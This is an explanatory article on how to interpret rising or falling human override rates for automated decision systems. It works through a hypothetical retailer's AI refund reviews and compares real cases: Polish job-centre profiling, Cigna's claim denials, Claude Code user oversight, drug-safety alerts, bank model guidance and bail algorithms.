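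The recorded override rate can also fall because reviewers change decisions without logging them, in which case customers may be no worse off. If reviewers correct 108 cases but fix 48 of them by phoning the billing team, since that is quicker than filling in the override form, the log will contain only 60 overrides.

### Telling them apart, cheapest check first

The retailer can work through the explanations in roughly this order:

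1. **Recount the overrides.** Check that the team still counts the same actions and divides by the same kinds of case, then compare the rate for each type of refusal before and after the drop. If the rate is steady within each type, the queue has changed and the reviewers probably have not.
2. **Count upheld objections.** Before the drop, 12 of the 30 wrongly refused customers objected each week. If 40% still do, staff should uphold about 4 objections a week if the AI system has improved and about 31 if reviewing has got worse.
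3. **Match payments to decisions.** Look for refunds on claims that the log lists as refused, and for claims that staff edited or entered again shortly before the system approved them.
4. **Audit the log.** Compare how long reviewers spent and which records they opened before and after the drop.
5. **Try an override and talk to the reviewers.** Reverse a test refusal with an ordinary login, then ask reviewers in confidence what changed at about the time the rate fell, such as a new form, a lower refund limit or a new manager.
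6. **Seed 15 errors over a week.** Reviewers should catch 10 or 11 if their catch rate is still 70%, but only 3 or 4 if it is 22%.
7. **Run a blind second review.** Among 300 approved refusals, it should turn up one or two wrong ones if the AI system has improved and about 12 if reviewing has got worse. This takes 30 hours.

This test needs far fewer seeds than the 118 per round required to detect a rise from 70% to 85%, because the gap here is much wider. A team with a 22% catch rate would catch seven or more of the 15 seeds only about 3% of the time.

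Counting upheld objections takes almost no work, but the results come late and depend on the staff who handle complaints. If those staff have also started to defer to the AI system, they will uphold few objections however many wrong refusals go out. The retailer can stop early if a simple check explains the whole drop, for example by finding 48 unrecorded refunds a week. It should not stop just because the simple checks found nothing wrong, since only seeding and blind review measure how well people and the system are deciding.

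*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends a similar mix of evidence, including approval times, rejection rates and tests with deliberately wrong proposals, wherever a company relies on human approval.

### Poland's job centres

Counsellors rarely overrode the algorithm that sorted Polish job seekers into three categories, called profiles, based on their scores on 24 questions. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, cites an early labour ministry report which found that counsellors had changed the algorithm's choice in 0.58% of cases.

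Few of the people who used the system would have attributed the low override rate to its accuracy. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in a government evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% thought it should change. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and said it could lead to discrimination. These findings don't provide an error rate, which would be hard to calculate because nobody had established which profile was right for a given person.

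Almost half of the counsellors (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once, so not knowing they could doesn't by itself explain the low rate. Each counsellor had 234 unemployed people on average, so a rate of 0.58% works out at one or two changes per caseload.

Effort and fear of the ministry's checks explain more of the low rate. To change a profile, a counsellor had to type a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded all changes. AlgorithmWatch names lack of time as the main reason for the low rate, followed by fear of repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned the decision. Ministry statistics support the point about time. In December 2014 the average profiling interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each of the 16 questions the counsellor had to fill in, and in 2015 more than two thirds of interviews took four minutes or less.

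Counsellors could also influence the result in a way that never appeared in the override figures. They asked questions as if they were open-ended, then picked the closest option from a list that the unemployed person could not see. The 22 possible answers to the question about what made it difficult to take up work did not include homelessness or a criminal record. For a homeless person, a counsellor might tick "too much competition" or "health restrictions". Counsellors also described making sure that the person ended up in the third profile whatever the score.

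In a later study, *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022), Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it, and worked around it without openly correcting it. The 0.58% override rate therefore understates how much staff shaped the outcomes, though their influence didn't necessarily protect anyone. Job centres had almost nothing to offer people in the third profile, who could neither check the answers recorded for them nor appeal.

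The 0.58% override rate alone is not enough to show that the counsellors had automation bias, and training them to resist it would have left the green warning, the written justification and the five-minute interview in place. *How Context Matters*, which also draws on the Polish case, argues that research has concentrated on mental limits such as automation bias and neglected the setting in which people work. It groups the influences on oversight under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

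A refund team can work around its software in the same way. Suppose a reviewer sees that the AI has treated the cracked kettle as an unwanted purchase. Instead of overriding the refusal, the reviewer changes the reason for return to "faulty" and reruns the claim, and the system approves it. The customer gets the money, but the log shows an AI approval and no override, so the developers never learn that the system misread the claim. The retailer can find these cases by counting how often the system's decision changed after staff edited the claim.

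### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Doctors at the US health insurer Cigna allegedly spent about a second per claim, compared with the few minutes per person that Polish counsellors had. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported on PxDx, software that compares a patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures Cigna considers acceptable for it. According to Becker's ASC's *Cigna sued over new AI-powered claims system*, ProPublica found that Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) also reports an allegation that a single medical director rejected 60,000 claims in a month. ProPublica and Clarkson, a law firm that represents patients, concluded that doctors could work at that speed only by confirming the algorithm's decisions in bulk.

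The arithmetic supports them, if the figures are right. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours in total. At that average, the doctors could have spent a full minute on at most 2% of the claims, even if they had spent no time on the rest.

Cigna rejects this account. In a motion to dismiss one of the lawsuits, quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*, it called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits rest on a "fundamental misunderstanding" of how PxDx works and when Cigna uses it.

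At the end of March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of a proposed class action against Cigna go ahead. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that he dismissed six named plaintiffs' claims that Cigna had wrongly denied them benefits, because the plaintiffs had not alleged enough facts, but allowed them to try again. In August 2026 the parties agreed to drop one plaintiff's claims, leaving two named plaintiffs, according to their *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

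A filing later that month, the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), records that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that lawyers were still questioning its witnesses, coordinating this with a second class action over PxDx in Connecticut. The parties proposed 29 October 2026 as the date for the plaintiffs to ask the court's permission to sue on behalf of a class. The schedule then in force set the trial for 30 November 2027, so it may be a long time before a court decides whether Cigna's reviews were adequate.

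Review times of about a second strongly suggest that nobody read most of the files, but they aren't evidence that the denials were wrong. If a plan doesn't cover a test for a certain diagnosis, software can detect this and a doctor can add little. Patients can still object that Cigna promised them a doctor's decision, which is one of the plaintiffs' main complaints. To learn how many denials were wrong, somebody would have to review a random sample of the files, as the US health department's inspectors did for Medicare Advantage.

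If doctors confirm PxDx decisions in batches, they will rarely reject one, whether the software is excellent or terrible, so an override rate would be almost no evidence of how well it works.

### When people stop approving each step

Polish counsellors and, according to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors rejected few decisions and exercised little open oversight. In a study of programmers, however, fewer case-by-case refusals did not mean less oversight.

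In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic published data on how people supervise Claude Code, its AI tool for writing software. Claude Code can edit files and run commands. Users can either approve each action or let the tool approve its own actions and interrupt it when they see a problem. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that new users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

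Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the tool. Newcomers check every action before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the tool run and step in when something goes wrong. Oversight would therefore appear to shrink with experience if one counted only refused actions, and to grow if one counted only interruptions.

Neither count shows whether people caught more mistakes. Part of the rise in interruptions may be automatic, because users who are no longer asked to approve an action can stop it only by interrupting. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up early. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints Anthropic's own caveat that Claude Code required manual approval of every action by default, so some of the shift may just reflect users adjusting the product to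 their taste as they got to know it.

Other research on programmers finds oversight that a count of refusals would miss. In the Claude Code sessions that *SWE-chat* (2026) analysed, users interrupted the AI in only 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it wrote, but they pushed back against its response after about 46% of their prompts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at Microsoft. They set limits before the AI started, planned the task with it, watched it work and reviewed the results. They also took shortcuts, such as treating code as correct once it had passed its tests.

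A company can also change the override rate by changing a setting. In August 2026 automatic approval became the default on most Claude Code plans, with software screening the actions. Users will now refuse fewer actions simply because they see fewer permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that a quarter of interactive sessions were already starting with these requests switched off. Anthropic says that its own and outside research suggests the new mode is safer than the way people typically handle the requests. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible because people readily approve things they see all day.

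The study therefore shows that a low override rate isn't always a sign of poor oversight, but the retailer can't copy the experienced programmers' method. Those programmers watch their own project and can often undo a bad edit. The retailer's reviewers don't see the harm a wrong refusal does, so if they waited for signs of trouble, they would be relying on customers to complain. Oversight before the decision is easier for the retailer to adopt. If a reviewer notices that the system counts from dispatch and persuades the developers to correct it, staff will no longer need to override decisions because of that fault, and the override rate will fall as a result of good oversight.

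### Whether a near-zero rate is a warning sign

Companies often hear that an override rate close to zero means their reviewers have stopped checking, and for the retailer this would be sound advice. Its reviewers overturn about 2% of correct refusals by mistake, so even if the AI system became perfect, they would still produce about 40 overrides a week, all of them wrong. A rate of 0.2%, or four overrides a week, would mean either that the reviewers were making these mistakes at most a tenth as often or that they had largely stopped making their own decisions. The second is much more likely, unless the cases or the evidence on the screen had become much clearer.

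The warning is weaker where mistaken overrides are naturally rare. Suppose the retailer corrects the start date, has the system ask for missing photographs before it proposes a refusal, and shows reviewers the delivery record beside each claim. Only 0.2% of proposed refusals are now wrong, and reviewers overturn 0.1% of the correct ones. With the catch rate still at 70%, a good system like this should produce an override rate of 0.24%, about five overrides a week, and roughly one wrong refusal a week should reach a customer.

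A manager who took the general advice literally might see the 0.24% and demand an override rate of at least 5%. Reviewers would then have to overturn 100 refusals a week, of which at most four could be wrong. To meet the target, they would have to pay at least 96 invalid claims a week.

The significance of a period without overrides also depends on the number of cases. At the original rate of 5.4%, a reviewer who handles 50 refusals a day has about a 6% chance of overturning none of them, so each reviewer can expect a day without overrides about every three weeks. A full week without one, over 250 refusals, would happen by chance about once in a million weeks. A manager should ignore a single day without overrides but investigate a full week, first checking whether that reviewer gets the same mix of cases as everyone else.

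A company that believes its low rate is deserved can support this with seeded errors and a blind review of approved refusals.

If the tests confirm that the system is that accurate, the retailer may no longer need people to check every refusal. Its 80 hours of weekly review cost £1,600 at £20 an hour and would now catch about three errors, so it would spend more than £500 to correct each wrongly refused £40 refund. Where the law does not require a person to take part, the retailer could review a random sample of refusals instead, tell customers that it does so, and spend some of the savings on making refusals easier to challenge.

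## What a high override rate can mean

Suppose instead that the retailer's override rate rises from 5.4% to 12%, so reviewers overturn 240 of the 2,000 weekly refusals. The refund manager may blame the AI system and its developers may blame the reviewers, and the formula linking the four rates is consistent with both explanations. If reviewers still catch 70% of wrong refusals and overturn 2% of correct ones, the system's error rate must have risen to (0.12 − 0.02) ÷ (0.70 − 0.02), or about 15%. If the system is still wrong 5% of the time and reviewers still catch 70% of its errors, they must now be overturning (0.12 − 0.05 × 0.70) ÷ 0.95, or about 9%, of correct refusals.

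| Average week | Before the rise | If the AI system got worse | If staff reverse more correct refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| System error rate | 5% | 14.7% | 5% |
| False override rate | 2% | 2% | 8.9% |
| Overrides of wrong refusals | 70 | 206 | 70 |
| Overrides of correct refusals | 38 | 34 | 170 |
| Wrong refusals that reach customers | 30 | 88 | 30 |
| Wrong outcomes, including wrong refunds | 68 | 122 | 200 |

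More careful reviewing alone can't explain the rise. If reviewers caught all 100 wrong refusals and still overturned 2% of the correct ones, the rate would reach only 6.9%.

If the AI system got worse, the reviewers are preventing most of the 294 wrong outcomes that would otherwise occur each week. Customers are still worse off than before, because 88 now receive a wrong refusal, up from 30. If the reviewers are the cause, the retailer pays £6,800 a week in £40 refunds that it does not owe, and it would have half as many wrong outcomes without review.

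### Auditing a sample of overrides

The retailer can usually find out in an afternoon which has happened. It draws 30 of last week's 240 overrides at random, and a senior colleague decides each claim again from the original evidence. At 6 minutes per claim, this takes three hours. About 26 of the 30 overrides should be justified if the AI system got worse, but only about 9 if staff are reversing more correct refusals.

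As in the blind review, the colleague should not know what the reviewers decided. Mixing in 30 approved refusals hides their decisions but takes another three hours.

A result in between suggests that both things have happened. If 18 of the 30 sampled overrides are justified, then about 144 of the week's overrides corrected a mistake and about 96 introduced one. If the catch rate is still 70%, the system's error rate would be about 10% and the false override rate about 5%. With a sample of only 30, the true share of justified overrides could be anywhere from 42% to 75%, so the retailer would need a larger sample to estimate more precisely how much each cause contributes.

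The audit also sets a minimum for the number of AI errors without relying on the seeded tests. If 206 overrides in a week were justified, the system proposed at least 206 wrong refusals, whatever the catch rate. The blind review of approved refusals is meant to show how many more errors the reviewers missed, which the audit cannot do.

### Where the extra overrides come from

Knowing whether most overrides are justified narrows the possible causes. The pattern of overrides in the log can narrow them further.

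| Explanation | Trace in the retailer's data | Likely result of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| The model is weak or out of date | Overrides climb slowly, or jump after an update or a new product line | Mostly justified |
| The threshold for refusing is too low | The queue grows, and overrides cluster among the refusals nearest the threshold | Mostly justified |
| Staff have information that the AI system lacks | Reviewers cite receipts, calls or records that the system never received | Mostly justified |
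| Staff think the written policy is unfair | Overrides cluster on one clause, and most reviewers make them | Mostly mistaken under the policy |
| Staff distrust the AI system after a visible mistake | The rate jumps on a particular date, even for claims that the fault did not affect | Mostly mistaken |
| Staff favour some customers or give in to insistent ones | Similar claims get different results depending on who makes them | Mostly mistaken |

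A model can go out of date even if nobody changes it. *Credit Card Lending*, a handbook from the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, warns that credit-scoring models get worse at separating good risks from bad as consumer behaviour, the economy and the products on offer change. The retailer's system might have been trained on claims about kettles and toasters and then be used for claims about electric bicycles, which arrive in several parcels on different days.

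Lowering the threshold for refusing claims can raise the override rate even if the model has not got worse. Suppose the system estimates how likely each claim is to be invalid and proposes refusing those above a set threshold. The retailer lowers the threshold to save money, which adds 600 proposed refusals a week, 280 of them wrong. Reviewers now see 2,600 proposed refusals a week, including 380 errors. At their usual catch and false override rates, they overturn about 310, or 12%. The retailer could undo this increase by restoring the old threshold, without the expense of retraining the model.

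Some companies have a high override rate by design. The OCC describes lenders whose software approves applicants with high scores, rejects those with low scores and sends borderline cases to staff. Staff ought to disagree with the software often on these cases, because they are the hardest for the software to decide.

Reviewers who disagree with the policy can look careless in the audit. Imagine that 110 of the 170 mistaken overrides concern customers who claimed one or two days late, often because they had been ill. The written policy allows no exceptions, so by the company's standard the system was right to refuse these claims and the reviewers were wrong to override it. But if all eight reviewers make the same exception, the retailer has learned that its staff disagree with the deadline. It can adopt the exception and have the system apply it too, or explain to staff why the deadline is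 strict. The auditor should record these cases separately, because training reviewers to read dates more carefully would not change their minds.

New information can raise the override rate without the AI system or its reviewers performing worse. If the retailer gives its reviewers courier records that the AI system lacks, they will find wrong refusals that nobody could have found before. The override rate and the measured error rate will both rise, and fewer customers will lose money they are owed.

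Pressure from customers is harder to detect because persistent customers may have better claims. Suppose reviewers overturn 25% of refusals (94 of 375) where the customer wrote three or more times while waiting for an answer, and 9% of other refusals (146 of 1,625). The retailer should audit overrides from both groups. If most overrides in both groups are justified, persistence probably indicates a good claim. If most overrides for persistent customers are mistaken, reviewers are giving in to pressure. Favouritism towards friends would appear as unusual pairings of reviewer and customer, which are less likely when cases are assigned at random.

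Uneven overrides can also disadvantage a whole group. Albright (2023) studied algorithmic recommendations to judges who set bail, the conditions on which a defendant goes free before trial. Lenient recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, partly because some judges followed the recommendations more than others. Similarly, a refund team that overrides mainly for customers who write confidently could treat equally valid claims differently, even if no reviewer intends it.

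### Distrust after a visible mistake

People can stop trusting an algorithm after seeing it fail, which is a form of algorithm aversion. In the best-known experiments, by Dietvorst and colleagues, people gave an algorithm's forecasts less weight after seeing it make errors, even though it still outperformed the human alternative, according to the summary in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026). In other experiments, however, lay people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person. People therefore don't automatically distrust software, and the retailer should look for an event that set off the distrust.

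The kettle refusal could be such an event. Suppose a newspaper reports it and the developers correct the start date within a day, but for the next month reviewers overturn more refusals of every kind, including refusals over damage, which never depended on the date. If the false override rate has risen from 2% to 9%, reviewers will overturn about 27 of the 300 correct refusals among the test claims instead of 6.

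Distrust may not make people better at picking out the worst advice, though it would do less harm if it did. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* also cites Sele and Chugunova's finding that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. Green reports that people in several experiments similarly discounted accurate advice and relied on inaccurate advice.

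A rise of this kind may pass as staff regain confidence. Override rates may rise for a while when a lender moves to a new system, according to *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a chapter of the credit card examination manual of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another US bank regulator. The retailer can wait out a rise after an update only if an audit shows that the new version is sound, because otherwise it may mistake a real fault for staff nervousness.

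### Drug-safety alerts

Medicine has long measured high override rates. When a doctor prescribes a drug on a hospital's computer, software may warn of an allergy, an interaction with another drug or too high a dose. The doctor overrides the alert by prescribing the drug anyway. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Pharmacists, doctors or other experts then assessed the overrides, usually using the patient's chart and published guidelines. The share they judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

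One study in the review, by Nanji and colleagues, covers outpatient care between 2009 and 2011 and separates alerts by type. The last column below is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that the experts judged inappropriate.

| Subject of the alert | Alerts that doctors overrode | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6 |
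| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5 |
| Drug outside the approved list | 85.0% | 57% | 37 |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% | 48 |
| Interaction between drugs | 60.2% | 12% | 53 |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69 |

Doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts at almost the same rate. Most of the overridden allergy alerts seem to have been unnecessary, while most of the overridden kidney alerts deserved attention. A hospital that looked only at the override rate would have treated both kinds of alert alike and might have switched them both off.

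Judgements about whether an override is appropriate are uncertain. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* also covers 2009 to 2011 and found that primary care staff overrode 60% of interaction alerts, the same rate as in Nanji's study. But its reviewers judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate, compared with 12% in Nanji's. Its sample was unusual, with 496 overrides by the 62 people who overrode most often. Different standards may explain much of the remaining difference. A retailer whose auditors disagree about what the policy allows could get equally inconsistent results from the same refunds.

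Inappropriate overrides can hurt people. Of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, five looked at harm from drugs, and all five associated inappropriate overrides with more harm.

More recent figures are no lower. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, counted 7,098 interaction alerts at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, during 2020. Doctors overrode 92.2% of them. In 33% of overrides, the doctor gave the reason "will monitor as recommended", and in 27.1% the doctor said they would adjust the dose as recommended. If the doctors did what they said, many of them followed the alert's advice even though they overrode it. But they may have picked whichever reason closed the window fastest.

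*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* points out that a doctor may override an alert while prescribing but later stop one of the drugs or order a heart tracing because of it. The log then records a rejected warning, although the warning changed the patient's care. In a survey, 88.4% of responding users rated the system at least moderately useful despite its high override rate. The paper also cites a study in which doctors overrode 87.3% of the most severe alerts. More than half of the alerts in that study concerned a common anti-nausea drug combined with other drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm, and doctors overrode 96.5% of those.

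One remedy is to show fewer alerts so that doctors take the rest more seriously. Poly and colleagues suggest first reducing the types that doctors are usually right to override, such as duplicate-drug and allergy alerts. The system in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* had screened its interaction alerts to limit unimportant ones, and staff still overrode 60% of 24,849 alerts. That is well below the 92.2% in Medina, but the two places differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to screening.

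The override rate can fall after such a cut even if doctors pay no more attention than before. Suppose they override 900 of 1,000 alerts, and the hospital removes 600 that everybody overrides. They now override 300 of 400, so the rate falls from 90% to 75%, although they treat the remaining alerts exactly as before. To tell whether doctors were paying more attention, the hospital would have to check whether they accept more of the important alerts it kept.

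Hospitals can also use a "hard stop", an alert that the doctor cannot simply dismiss. Poly and colleagues think hard stops may reduce inappropriate overrides but urge caution. If the retailer blocked overrides, its override rate would drop to zero, but 70 customers a week would lose their refunds because reviewers could no longer correct the wrong refusals.

### What bank regulators made of frequent overrides

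For 15 years, US bank regulators treated a high override rate mainly as evidence about the model. In SR 11-7, guidance issued in April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC told banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how well they turned out. They described a high rate, or overrides that consistently improve results, as "often a sign" that the model needs revision or redevelopment. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* handbook reproduces the passage.

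Successful overrides show that oversight works, but they can still count against the model because they can reveal mistakes that developers could fix. If the retailer's reviewers keep correcting the same mistake by looking up the delivery date, the developers can have the system look it up, and customers will no longer depend on a reviewer noticing the mistake. The rule is less helpful when staff cause the rise in overrides. Retraining the system on the 170 mistaken overrides in the example would teach it to pay invalid claims. The retailer should therefore audit the overrides before it revises the model, as the instruction to evaluate reasons implies.

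The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with the OCC and the FDIC on 17 April, replaced SR 11-7 and does not mention overrides. Under the new guidance, a bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or redevelop a model whose results persistently miss the bank's own performance thresholds. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, the kinds most likely to answer customers, and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them. It also states that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for not following it. On the same day the OCC withdrew its model risk handbook and its 1997 guidance on credit scoring, according to its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), which adds that the regulators planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI. A company can still follow the old rule as good practice, but should not present it as current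 supervisory policy.

Lenders also separate overrides by direction, which a single rate doesn't show. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007) defines a low-side override as giving credit to an applicant below the cut-off score, and a high-side override as refusing one above it. Each rate has its own denominator. If a lender has 7,000 applicants above the cut-off and 3,000 below it, the high-side rate is a share of the 7,000 and the low-side rate is a share of the 3,000.

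| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| High-side overrides, out of 7,000 | 350 (5%) | 170 (2.4%) |
| Low-side overrides, out of 3,000 | 240 (8%) | 420 (14%) |
| All overrides, out of 10,000 | 590 (5.9%) | 590 (5.9%) |

The overall rate is the same in both quarters, but in the second the lender accepts many more applicants whom its model rates as risky. The FDIC warns that a high volume of overrides is "equivalent to having no cut-off score". It also asks examiners to investigate when a lender makes no exceptions to its policy, because the policy may be too vague to set clear limits.

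The retailer measures only how often staff override refusals, because nobody reviews approvals. If it added a sample of approvals to the review queue, it should report the override rates for refusals and approvals separately.

The FDIC manual also sorts overrides by reason. In an informational override, staff know something that the score leaves out, such as the contents of a courier's receipt. In a policy override, they apply a special rule from management, such as refunding everyone whose parcel was delayed by a storm. In an intuitional override, they rely on their own judgement, perhaps because the customer sounds honest. These labels would help the retailer find out why overrides have risen, if reviewers use them accurately. *Model Management Best Practices*, a blog series from the credit-scoring company FICO, advises lenders to eliminate vague reason codes such as "general" or "miscellaneous",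 which busy staff could choose for everything.

### Whether overrides improve decisions

A lender can see whether the applicants it approved against the model's advice repaid their loans, but not whether those it refused would have. Researchers who study judges face the same problem, because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date or commit a crime outside. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) overcame this problem for bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic US city, where judges saw an algorithm's risk score and its recommendation to release or detain, and often overrode the recommendation.

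The study relies on the court having assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so that strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Lenient judges released people whom strict judges would have detained, and how those people behaved helps to estimate what the detained defendants would have done. Angelova and colleagues used these estimates to work out how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. They compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, because releasing more people leads to more misconduct whatever the judge's skill.

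On average, judges who overrode the algorithm increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. In their overrides, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm would have done, and nearly 70% did no better than choosing at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms and judges, notes that the study included only 62 judges, so that 10% is about six people.

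Override rates would not have identified the good judges, because they and the other judges overrode about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The good judges differed in their use of information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the other judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The other judges also put too much weight on details that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which a defendant on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they detained more low-risk people, without a detectable reduction in misconduct.

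Outside pressure can change override rates without improving decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little throughout.

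Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which hiring managers who overrode recommendations more often ended up with worse hires overall. *Risk Assessment Overrides* found that US federal probation officers did not improve predictions of reoffending when they changed a tool's risk ratings. By contrast, *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) reports suggestive but not conclusive evidence that college advisers who used their discretion alongside an algorithm helped students do better.

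The results differ partly because some people have more useful information than others. The child welfare staff in Allegheny County could open the correct records when the tool had misread them, and they resisted many of its errors. Judges have to predict behaviour, and much of what they learn in court may be distracting. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of radiologists in which an algorithm's predictions made correct decisions more likely, on average, only when the radiologists also received contextual information.

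The findings also depend on which outcome is measured. A hiring manager may value something that the company's records do not measure, so a "worse" hire could be the one the manager wanted. The bail study is less open to this objection, because judges must by law consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar under several definitions of it.

The retailer may find similar differences between types of claim. Overrides on lateness, which reviewers can check against a delivery record, may nearly all be justified, while overrides on suspected fraud may be little better than chance.

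The retailer may also find large differences between reviewers. Suppose two reviewers each overturn 30 of the 250 refusals they review in a week, and a colleague audits all 60 overrides. The colleague finds that 26 of the first reviewer's overrides were justified, but only 9 of the second's. Both reviewers have a 12% override rate, but if the software assigns cases at random, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference in how many overrides were justified. Angelova and colleagues suggest learning from the most skilled decision-makers and, where that fails, limiting the discretion of the least skilled. The retailer could start by asking the first reviewer which records they open before deciding.

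## Tracking override rates over time and acting on them

A fall in the override rate from 5.4% to 3%, or a rise to 12%, would be obvious. Most changes are smaller, and a refund manager who sees 5.1% one week and 5.9% the next can't tell by eye whether the difference reflects a real change. The retailer therefore needs to decide in advance which changes to investigate and who will investigate them.

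### A baseline and its limits

The retailer should begin with a seeded test, because otherwise its "normal" rate may come from a team that was already approving refusals unread. It then records the override rate for 12 weeks without changing the AI system, the refund policy or the review screen. Over 24,000 refusals, an average of 5.4% is accurate to within about 0.3 percentage points. This baseline is how often this team overrides this system while catching about 70% of the system's errors, and it should not be treated as a target.

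Control limits mark the range in which a weekly figure should almost always fall if nothing has changed. Factories have used them since the 1920s to monitor defects. For a baseline rate *r*₀ and *n* reviewed cases a week, the usual limits are:

*r*₀ ± 3√(*r*₀(1 − *r*₀)/*n*)

With 5.4% and 2,000 cases, this becomes:

0.054 ± 3 × √(0.054 × 0.946 ÷ 2,000) = 0.054 ± 0.015

The limits are about 3.9% and 6.9%, or 78 and 138 overrides a week. If nothing has changed, the weekly rate will fall outside them by chance about once in seven years. Replacing the 3 in the formula with a 2 would narrow the range but produce a false alarm about every five months.

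The limits depend on the number of cases. In a quiet week with 1,000 refusals, they widen to 3.3% and 7.5%, so the retailer should recalculate them each week.

Limits this wide detect modest changes slowly. If the true rate rose to 6.5%, only about one week in five would cross the upper limit. A common additional rule is to investigate when eight weeks in a row fall on the same side of the baseline. At a true rate of 6.5%, any given eight-week period would have about an 80% chance of meeting that condition.

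The formula also assumes that claims are independent, an assumption that fails when a pallet of badly packed kettles produces 40 nearly identical claims. If two or three of the 12 baseline weeks fall outside the limits, either the process was not stable or the limits are too narrow. The retailer should investigate those weeks and, if it finds no fault, base the limits on the variation it observed.

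An update to the AI system or a new refund policy makes the old baseline unreliable. The retailer then needs a new seeded test and a new average override rate.

### Breaking the rate down

The retailer should chart each decision type separately, because increases in one type can offset decreases in another and leave the total steady. This happened at the lender whose staff made fewer high-side overrides and more low-side ones.

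The retailer should also chart each reviewer, but over longer periods. A reviewer with 250 cases a week can have anywhere from 3 to 24 overrides without crossing the limits. Over a month of 1,000 cases, the range is 33 to 75, which is narrower relative to the number of cases. With 40 charts a week, the retailer should expect a false alarm about every nine weeks, so a single crossing justifies looking at some files but not disciplining anyone.

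Differences in override rates between customer groups are important but easy to misread. For example, reviewers might overturn 48 of 1,600 refusals (3%) in a month for customers who wrote in a language other than English, and 384 of 6,400 (6%) for everyone else. The AI system may be more accurate on the first group's claims, or reviewers may be checking those claims less closely because they take longer to read. A blind review of refusals that reviewers approved in each group would show which group receives more wrong refusals, which the override rates alone cannot show.

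If the AI system gives a confidence score with each proposal, the retailer can also compare override rates at different scores:

| The AI's stated confidence | Refusals in a week | Overrides | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70% | 300 | 45 | 15% |
| 70% to 90% | 700 | 42 | 6% |
| Above 90% | 1,000 | 21 | 2.1% |

A useful score would produce this pattern, but so would reviewers who see a high score and stop reading. To find out which is happening, the retailer can hide the score in a random half of the cases and include some seeded errors that the system proposed with high confidence. If reviewers catch more of those errors when they can't see the score, showing it is causing them to miss errors.

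### Who investigates and who can stop the system

A limit is of little use if a manager can explain away every crossing. The retailer should write down beforehand who acts on each kind of warning and what that person may do. One possible set of rules is:

| Warning | Who acts | What they do or may order |
|---|---|---|
| The override rate leaves its limits, or stays on one side of the baseline for eight weeks | An analyst outside the refund team | Starts the checks for a low or high rate within one working day |
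| Staff uphold more than 22 objections in a week, compared with a normal 12 | The head of customer service | Can order a full check of every refusal of the affected type |
| Several refusals show the same fault | Any reviewer, with the shift manager confirming the same day | Can stop the AI system from refusing claims of that type |

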